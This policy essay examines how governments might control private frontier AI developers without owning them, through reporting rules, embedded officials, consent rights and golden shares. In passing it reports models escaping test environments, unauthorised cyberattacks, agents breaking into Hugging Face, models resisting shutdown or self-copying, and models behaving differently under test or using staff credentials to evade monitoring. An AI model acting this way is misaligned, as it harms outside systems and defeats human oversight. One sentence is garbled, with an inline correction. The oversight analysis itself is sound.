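# How governments could take effective control of private frontier AI projects without nationalising them

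## What it means to control an AI developer without owning it

A few private companies, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. These systems now matter for hacking, intelligence work, military planning and biology, and governments want a say in what the companies do with them. The most direct way to get it is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company, normally paying the shareholders, and runs it. A government can also seek effective control, which is the practical ability to decide what a company does on the matters the state cares about, without taking ownership.

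Ordinary companies also separate ownership from decision-making. Shareholders vote for directors, who decide with managers what the company builds and sells. Takeover law reflects this. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control for US investment screening, in which the government reviews purchases of companies and can block them. The definition covers any power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether through a majority of the votes, a board seat, a special share, a contract or "other means". According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union* guide, control in European merger law means "decisive influence", the ability to impose or block strategic decisions, and strong economic links can be enough to create it.

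An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) shows that control can be separate from ownership. Two investors each hold 49 per cent of a partnership and a general partner holds 2 per cent. If the general partner alone decides important matters, it alone has control. If each investor can also veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

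These rules are meant to identify buyers who gain control of a company, and the American one counts a power even if its holder has never used it. Applied to a government and an AI company, that test would overstate the government's control, because a legal right to veto a decision has no effect if officials learn of the decision a month late.

### What a state would have to reach

A frontier project is the staff, computing power, models and plans a company uses to develop AI systems at the current limit of capability. Officials can take control of some of these much more easily than others.

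The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest part to control. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it, and a stolen or published copy cannot be recalled. The officials behind a November 2026 California report on AI safety concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to switch off, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from US companies and so has fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. That is conjecture, but it illustrates how jurisdiction over a company differs from possession of its models.

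Computing power means large numbers of specialised chips working together. A developer needs them to train a model and to run it for customers. Many developers rent at least part of this capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, so a third party may be able to cut it off. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators" for this reason. The chips sit in data centres, which have their own large supplies of electricity and cooling. A data centre cannot be moved abroad overnight, and police or inspectors can enter it if it is in their own country.

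Researchers at a frontier project can resign. The core team may number only a few hundred people, and much of what they know about why one training run failed and the next worked exists nowhere else. The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the state has far more coercive leverage, a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

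Finally, a government could control the decisions that boards and executives make about budgets, contracts, partners and sites. These decisions direct everything else in the company, so officials who can bind the board may never need to control its chips directly.

### The decisions that matter

Six decisions recur in almost every proposal for state control:

- Starting a training run. This commits a great deal of computing power and largely settles what the next model will be able to do. Before the run there is a plan to stop; afterwards there are weights to guard.
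- Using a model internally. A company can set a new model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it, including research on the model's successor.
- Releasing a model to the public.
- Choosing who gets access. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. A government may also want access for itself, on its own terms.
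- Sharing weights with a partner, a foreign affiliate or the whole world.
- Moving assets or headquarters, which can take chips, staff or legal title beyond the state's reach.

A state that controlled only the release of models would have no control over those still in testing, though release gets most of the attention because it happens in public. Governor Gavin Newsom's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Newsom's experts therefore want independent checks during training and development as well as at deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successor.

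### Four requirements

Officials can control any of these decisions only if they learn of it in time, have legal authority over it, understand the work well enough to give a sensible order, and can enforce that order. The Californian proposals are a useful example because their drafters had to consider all four conditions.

The experts would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Even with the shorter deadline, officials would learn of an incident only after it had happened. They would need advance notice of a training run or a transfer of weights.

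UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state cannot yet order a model's immediate shutdown under the proposed scheme, because the recommendations do not bind anyone until legislators approve them. Federal authority is less clear. After the US government's order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 model, The Cairo Review could not identify who had the authority to decide whether a frontier model should be released, delayed or changed, and described agencies and companies improvising a process.

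Enforcement requires executives to obey orders and, in a difficulty peculiar to AI, to be able to control the system itself. Under the Californian plan, a shutdown order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. To ensure that developers could carry out such an order, the experts would make large developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down. They would also have independent bodies test periodically whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

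Understanding is probably the hardest of the four to acquire. A legislature can create authority in weeks, but building a staff able to judge a training run takes much longer. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Governments can borrow expertise from outside auditors, but those auditors depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The Californian experts suggest that state officials, instead of the companies, might assign the evaluations.

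The same test applies to a state that owns a company outright. Ownership gives the state authority and some power to enforce its decisions, but it does not give ministers the expertise to understand a safety evaluation.

### From visibility to ownership

State involvement tends to deepen in steps, which The Cairo Review describes. The first step is visibility, where officials learn what the company is doing through mandatory reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters, but the company still makes the decisions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is an example. It made developers share safety-test results by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies fill defence orders first and demand information from industry.

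The second step is conditional permission, under which officials may refuse what the company proposes. They might hold back a deployment, restrict the release of weights or limit a dangerous capability to approved users. At the third step, officials begin to direct the company. The Cairo Review calls this operational integration and says it would include classified development work, government allocation of computing capacity, priority access to chips and electricity, and secure facilities for selected models. It expects outright nationalisation only if those measures fail or a crisis intervenes, though a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

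The power to grant or refuse permission differs more from the power to direct work than the sequence suggests, because a government that can veto a release still cannot make reluctant researchers build a good model.

Reporting rules and state ownership can be placed on one scale because control attaches to particular decisions. This answers the fair objection that most industries are heavily regulated without being considered state-controlled. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market but has little say in what its maker researches next. Similarly, an AI developer might need permission to release a model but remain free to use it internally, in which case the state controls one decision out of six.

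Governments also do not always take these steps in order. China began with strong supervision, through model registration, procurement, allocation of computing power and informal guidance. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them. The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but a minority stake in an AI developer might give a government no say over any of the six decisions.

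Officials need a legal basis for each step, and there are three kinds. Existing statutory powers are ones a legislature has already granted and officials can use in normal times. Emergency powers are usually also statutory, but officials may use them only while defined emergency conditions hold. New law gives officials a power they lack, but the legislature must pass it first.

Current American proposals differ in whether they use existing powers or require new law. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October 2026, has 120 days to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under "existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. California's shutdown proposal would create an emergency power through new law. AP reported that several bills were circulating in Congress in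 early December 2026 without agreement on their core ideas. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe that the executive branch can move very quickly, but think it too capricious to rely on.

### Two predictions from 2024

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across all kinds of tasks. He expected a scare to trigger the project, perhaps a model hacking critical systems by itself, after which Washington would move as suddenly as it did over Covid in March 2020. His reasons were that no private company could protect its model weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, that no chief executive should command what would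 amount to a weapon of mass destruction, and that ordinary regulation could not keep up with a situation that changed every week. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that the idea also had official support from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke disagreed with him the same year. They expected the US government to gradually increase its control over private AI developers without owning them, by combining separate policy measures and adding more as its security worries grew. They called this soft nationalization, and expected the government to buy or seize companies only as a last resort. Their preliminary list had thirteen groups of measures, including officials stationed in the companies, board seats, approval of large training runs and restrictions on customers. They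 presented this as a forecast and did not recommend the measures.

Cheng and Katzke argue partly that full nationalisation would be very difficult. Several frontier projects sit inside corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other businesses depend on them, and American politicians credit private competition with the country's lead in AI. A sufficiently frightened government might nationalise them anyway. Cheng and Katzke's other argument is stronger because it concerns what the government would gain from ownership. If officials already decide who may use a model and how the company guards its weights, owning the company would gain them little and would bring a compensation bill and years of litigation.

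Cheng and Katzke, however, overstated their disagreement with Aschenbrenner when they took him to be predicting that the government would nationalise all frontier research. He wrote that the Project need not look like "literal nationalization", and imagined something closer to a joint venture of developers, cloud companies and the state, or to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. His version could still have private shareholders. Unlike Cheng and Katzke, he predicted consolidation, in which the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions, and the core researchers would move to a secure site under one chain of command.

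None of that has happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his forecasts as of 21 May 2026, found that most of his technological forecasts had come true or were on track, but that laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions and the Defense Production Act had not been used for such a project. The main events of 2026 are much closer to what Cheng and Katzke describe. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Fable 5 order, Executive Order 14409 and September's voluntary White House accord all affect what companies may do but leave them privately owned. Public ownership was still only a demand in October, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

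I would not score this as a clean win, however, is the sort of caution that the two forecasts deserve for different reasons.

 

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "The two forecasts call for caution, for different reasons."]

Cheng and Katzke's prediction was hard to get wrong, because almost any policy short of buying a developer would support it. They also expected control to tighten progressively, but Executive Order 14409 rejected licensing and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The Cairo Review's prediction that soft nationalisation will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation fits 2026 better.

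Aschenbrenner's predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, and his deadline has not passed. Frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which is part of the scare he anticipated, but the companies remain separate. The real test would be a larger shock. If the government responded by merging the leading projects under one command, he would have foreseen it early. His account of the Project would be largely wrong if the response were only more orders and agreements.

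## Officials placed inside the company

A government that wants to hear of a company's decisions before they are carried out can use an embedded official, a person stationed inside the company who reports to the state. Governments have used embedded officials in nuclear power, banking and defence for decades. How much these officials achieve depends on details that a law or contract has to settle beforehand.

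The rules must settle who appoints the official, since one whom the company helped to choose starts with divided loyalties. They also specify which files, computer systems and conversations with staff the official has access to, and whether the company gets warning of a visit. They name the office the official reports to and state whether the official can halt an activity personally or can only alert an agency with that power. A company that refuses entry has to lose something it values, such as a licence, or the official's access will in effect depend on the company's consent.

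Observers have the narrowest powers and only watch and report. Gatekeepers can block particular actions, usually through a seat on the board. Managers give orders that the staff must follow.

### Observers at reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. The NRC hires and pays them. A federal regulation requires the plant's operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, subject to security and radiation rules. The regulation also forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk through the plant, read its logs, sit in on meetings and report to a regional NRC office. They cannot shut down a reactor, but the NRC can order a shutdown, fine the operator or suspend its licence. Operators cannot legally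 run a plant without a licence, so they cannot realistically refuse inspectors entry.

Bank examiners work in a similar way but in much larger teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can lose its charter if it blocks the examination of an affiliate. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had roughly 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on its premises.

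That year JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in its chief investment office, a unit where neither regulator had stationed anyone. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the portfolio out of its standard reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had not pressed for the missing data. More than a hundred examiners with strong legal powers missed the position, largely because they relied on the bank's own account of where its risks lay. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because giving the examiners more authority would not have fixed that reliance.

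### Gatekeepers at foreign-owned contractors

When a foreign company owns an American business with classified contracts, the Pentagon has to keep classified information from the owner. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to proxy holders, who are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to either company. The owner nominates the proxy holders, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves them. The proxy holders then govern the business almost independently of the owner, which has a say in only a few matters, such as a merger, the sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing.

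Under a special security agreement, which is less severe, the owner keeps seats on the board, but cleared outside directors must outnumber its representatives. Those directors sit with cleared executives on a security committee that controls access to classified and export-controlled information and supervises contact with the parent company. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, runs its American subsidiary this way. If the arrangement breaks down, the agency can end the subsidiary's classified work by withdrawing its clearance.

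Proxy holders and outside directors differ from ordinary officials because the company pays them and they must protect its legitimate business interests as well as national security. Their security task is limited to keeping foreign influence away from secrets, so the arrangement would need substantial changes to cover the safety of a training run. It works because the contractor wants classified business, but an AI developer that earns most of its money from ordinary customers could refuse it.

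### Managers in wartime Britain

During the Second World War, Defence Regulation 55 allowed British ministers to appoint an "authorised controller" to all or part of a private business. The minister's order set out the controller's functions. The managers had to run the business as the controller directed, and disobedience was an offence. The shareholders kept their shares, so the government had effective control without ownership.

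Ministers did not always find appointing a controller sufficient. In 1943 the government, unhappy with bomber production at the aircraft maker Short Brothers, also took over the company's shares. A controller would have a harder task in an AI company than in an aircraft factory. The bomber had already been designed, and other engineering firms had executives who knew how to organise a production line. A controller at an AI developer would have to choose between research plans that even the company's own staff dispute.

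### Party committees and posted officials in China

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. According to official figures, about 73 per cent of private companies had one in 2017. The documented powers of these organisations in private firms are modest. They promote party policy, oversee compliance with the law and lead the trade union and youth league. In state-owned firms, the constitution gives the party committee the role of discussing and deciding major matters.

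It is reasonable to infer that party committees have influence beyond those powers. A private company in China depends on officials for permits, land and often finance, and its party secretary may also be a senior manager, so an informal request could carry great weight. The Cairo Review lists party-state channels among the ways Beijing shapes corporate behaviour. But outsiders seldom see what a committee asked for, so it is hard to tell whether a company is obeying or being cautious on its own. Special management shares, which give Chinese state bodies votes or board seats at some internet companies, are better documented.

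In September 2019 the city of Hangzhou announced it would post officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, the carmaker Geely and the drinks company Wahaha. The city described the officials as government affairs representatives who would pass on information and help projects through the bureaucracy. Alibaba said its representative would act as a bridge to the government and would not interfere in operations. On the public record, these officials were liaison staff with a weaker role than an NRC inspector. They may well have reported more than the announcement suggested, but nobody has published evidence of an official overruling a company.

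### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI developers have also begun to admit outsiders, but the companies invited them. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work on its premises with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

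Two people familiar with the negotiations, however, told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

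Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Faculty for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed with a developer while doing other significant business with it.

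METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier have far less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

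OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

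In an NPR story reprinted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the four assessors has access to the internal Slack where OpenAI's employees talk to each other. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

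In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The published terms support this conclusion, since evaluators who can speak only to approved staff do not have the same access as an employee.

These evaluators work for their own organisations, and none reports to a government. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers have given it free access to their models. The evaluators can put pressure on a company by publishing embarrassing findings, but they cannot stop a training run. A company that ended the arrangement would break a promise or a contract, but it would not risk losing a licence.

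No public record shows a government stationing its own staff at a frontier developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. Pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409 also lets officials examine a model without being based at the company. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but the measures he described on My View with Lara Trump concern how companies report incidents (MeriTalk, 2026).

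Alibaba is the closest to an exception, because it received one of Hangzhou's representatives in 2019 and now develops large AI models. It is not publicly known whether that posting continues or ever involved AI research. A company could also have an official posted there secretly, particularly if intelligence agencies already use its models.

### One official and several thousand agents

The Cairo Review lists a major training run that officials learn about too late among the events that could push Washington towards much tighter control. A government could post an official to a developer to learn about any risky run before it starts. But if the company had 3,000 AI agents doing research, and each submitted 20 computing jobs a day, the official would have 60,000 jobs to check. At ten seconds per entry, reading a single day's list would take about 167 hours.

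A very large training run is easy for an official inside the company to discover early. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report plans for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many. The company has to reserve those chips well in advance, so an official who attends the meeting where managers allocate computing power would probably hear of the run weeks before it starts.

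Smaller training runs are harder to detect. A company might take an existing model and train it for a few days to hack more effectively or to do AI research without supervision, so the official needs triggers besides size. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes reports at regular intervals, after each fixed increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list. She sets the reporting thresholds well below the level at which development must pause, to give officials time to react. Her design is for a project under direct government control, but the triggers would suit a private company equally well.

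The official would need roughly these records and meetings:

| Source | What it would reveal | How a run could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing plan and allocation meetings | Which team has reserved chips, how many and when | A team splits one run into several small reservations |
| Register of planned runs | The starting model, training tasks, purpose and network access | The team files late or describes the purpose vaguely |
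| Log of submitted jobs | What people and agents have actually asked the cluster to do | The important entry sits among 60,000 others |
| Agent permissions and security alerts | Which agents can start jobs or change their own limits | An agent uses a person's credentials |
| Tests of the previous model | Whether it already showed a capability on the list | The model behaves differently under test |
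| Risk reviews and written approvals | Who objected, and who accepted the risk | The objection stays in a private chat |

The official would need more than read access, because an agent can submit a job in the middle of the night. The software that allocates chips would have to reject any job above the size limit, or with a listed purpose, unless a named manager had approved it. It would also send the official a copy of the approval and hold the job for, say, 72 hours. A separate check on small jobs that share a model or dataset would catch most attempts to avoid the limit by splitting a run.

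The official also needs somebody to call. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But if no agency has legal authority to extend the 72-hour hold, the run can start when the hold ends, even if the official has raised a warning.

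METR's team at Anthropic could perhaps do much of this monitoring with its current access, though it has no public duty to warn a government. The assessors at OpenAI could not do so, because their access covers only selected subjects and they cannot read the conversations in which a team might first mention its plans.

### Dependence, capture and scarce expertise

Even complete logs are of little use to an official who cannot get through them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key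 details. An official in the same position would depend on the company for the records and, quite possibly, on the company's model to summarise them.

Independent records are a partial remedy. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a developer has reserved, and officials can draw random samples of raw logs instead of accepting the developer's summary. Government examiners also have an advantage over private evaluators, because lying to a federal official is a crime.

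Employees are often the best source of information, if they dare to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel, in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case, backed by stronger protection for whistleblowers.

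Capture happens when an official comes to see matters as the company does. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the New York Fed and found its staff too deferential to the banks. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. The NRC generally reassigns resident inspectors after at most seven years, and US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the job before they can work for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

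The financial temptations in AI are unusually large. The Information, cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. A civil servant could make a fortune by accepting one job offer, so a one-year ban might deter very few people.

Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes separate project teams, central control over who can join a channel, and training in which staff practise deflecting sensitive questions. A government would need precautions at least as strict, especially if the same officials rotated between rival companies.

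Rotation also conflicts with the need for expertise. Bank examiners can draw on decades of accounting practice, but researchers still disagree about how to test an AI system. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where the tests took place. Moving an official who has spent two years learning how one developer trains its models wastes much of that knowledge.

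The small number of evaluators is a further problem. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but JPMorgan has a hundred or so examiners, which supports his point.

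Some proposals would make better use of the few experts available. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four assurance levels for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A shared scale would help a government decide which audits need its best experts and which can be less thorough. MINT Research also describes tests that hide the examiner's questions from the developer, which would let officials use classified material without disclosing it.

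Government teams can already find things that developers miss. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. At first its experts thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself, they could take over a user's session about half the time. Governments have long had specialists in this kind of computer security. Judging whether a planned training run is dangerous takes a different skill, and most of the people who have it work for the developers.

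## Government consent rights over major decisions

A consent right is a standing rule that a company may not take any decision on a fixed list without government approval. Managers still run the business and decide what to propose, but the government can veto the listed decisions. If the company did not have to wait for approval, an official who discovered a dangerous training run could only raise the alarm.

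The drafters have to describe each decision that needs consent precisely enough for a manager to recognise it. The rules must also require the company to notify officials before it acts, with enough detail for them to judge the plan. Officials need a deadline for responding, and the rules must settle what happens if they miss it. If silence counts as approval, a busy office will let some decisions through by accident, but treating it as refusal means the office can paralyse the company by doing nothing.

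Finally, a company that acts without consent must face a penalty. Laws often make the unauthorised act void. This works well for a merger, because a court can treat the shares as never having changed hands, but it does nothing about model weights that a company has already published.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share is a share, often of trivial value, that gives a government vetoes or appointment rights. Governments have usually kept one when privatising a strategic company. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defence companies. The US government obtained its first in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel.

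President Biden had blocked the purchase. Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that screens foreign purchases. The agreement is confidential, but the vetoes appear in US Steel's charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints. Under the June 2025 text, US Steel needs written consent to:

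- change the charter itself, with limited exceptions;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the capital investments it has promised;
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control;
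- disregard the government's recommendations on trade cases;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot prices over six months fall below 85 per cent of a published index;
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from some commercial loans and research aid;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030;
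- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they benefit the business.

While Trump is president, he or a person he chooses must give the consent. The power to give it later passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated this power to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board. The share pays no dividend.

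If the companies act without the required consent, the act is void and they also risk losing the purchase. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* keeps the acquisition prohibited unless they sign the security agreement and keep complying with it. The list of vetoes sets no deadline for the president to answer, so a slow reply could have the same effect as a refusal.

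The government used the share within three months. In September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Fortune (2025) reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan, he warned the company that Trump would use his veto. US Steel then reversed its decision.

The White House and US Steel disagree about whether the government blocked the company's plan to stop processing at a plant. The White House said it had done so "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). US Steel declined to discuss that claim at the time. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, Burritt denies that Trump vetoed anything, but accepts that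 the company would need approval to close a plant. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" and indicated that the government had not had to use the share, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

These accounts are compatible if Lutnick made a threat and nobody ever signed a formal refusal. The company seems to have announced its plan without asking for consent. It may have had an argument for doing so, though the threat meant that neither side had to test it. The charter allows a plant to be temporarily idle, which might cover one that stops processing steel but keeps paying its workers.

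The US Steel list would cover only one of an AI developer's six most important decisions, which is whether to move assets or headquarters. A different charter could cover training, internal use, release and weights just as easily. It would be harder for the government to obtain the share. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article that favours the arrangement, notes that the government can get such an agreement only if the business consents. US Steel consented because its owners wanted to sell to a foreign buyer. An American-owned developer with no such sale pending would need to want something else from Washington before it consented. Otherwise, Congress would have to pass a law.

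A government can use a veto to block a company's decisions, but rarely to make it act. US Steel's investment clause is a partial exception, because barring the company from delaying its promised spending in effect requires it to spend. Nippon Steel had committed $11 billion. A government could similarly require an AI developer to get its consent before shrinking a security team or withdrawing a service from the armed forces. That would protect the team's budget and keep the service online, but it would not make the developer improve either.

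### Special management shares in China

Since 2020, Chinese state investors have taken stakes of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of several internet companies. These special management shares, which foreign commentators also call golden shares, are usually in the subsidiary that holds the company's Chinese licences. In 2020, an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of the social network company Weibo. Weibo has told American investors that the stake lets its holder appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain content decisions and future financing.

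State bodies bought a similar stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained one of its three board seats. According to press accounts of the subsidiary's filings, they have a say over investment plans, mergers and senior appointments. ByteDance owns both TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. According to Techdirt's summary, TikTok maintains that the stake applies only to the Douyin business.

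A content veto could plausibly cover a public chatbot, since its answers are content, and a vote on investment could cover the purchase of chips. A training run inside another subsidiary could fall outside both. The effect of the shares is also hard to measure, because officials can already refuse a licence or withhold a model's registration. A company that expects them to do so has little reason to test the exact limits of a 1 per cent holding.

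### Public equity with and without votes

The American proposals of 2026 for public stakes in AI companies are mostly about sharing profits, but Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to use the shares to influence company decisions. His bill would make any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half its stock to a public fund. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary quoted in the Associated Press article *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

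With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat any shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. Shareholders seldom vote on what a company trains or releases, so the board seats matter more. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reports that the government would have equal board representation, so its directors could block any proposal that comes to the board. Managers could still make smaller decisions without board approval.

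Sanders would also have to override some unusual corporate structures. The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares with extra votes. Anthropic has given a trust the right to elect most of its directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A government that owned half of the ordinary stock in such a company could therefore have far less than half of the power.

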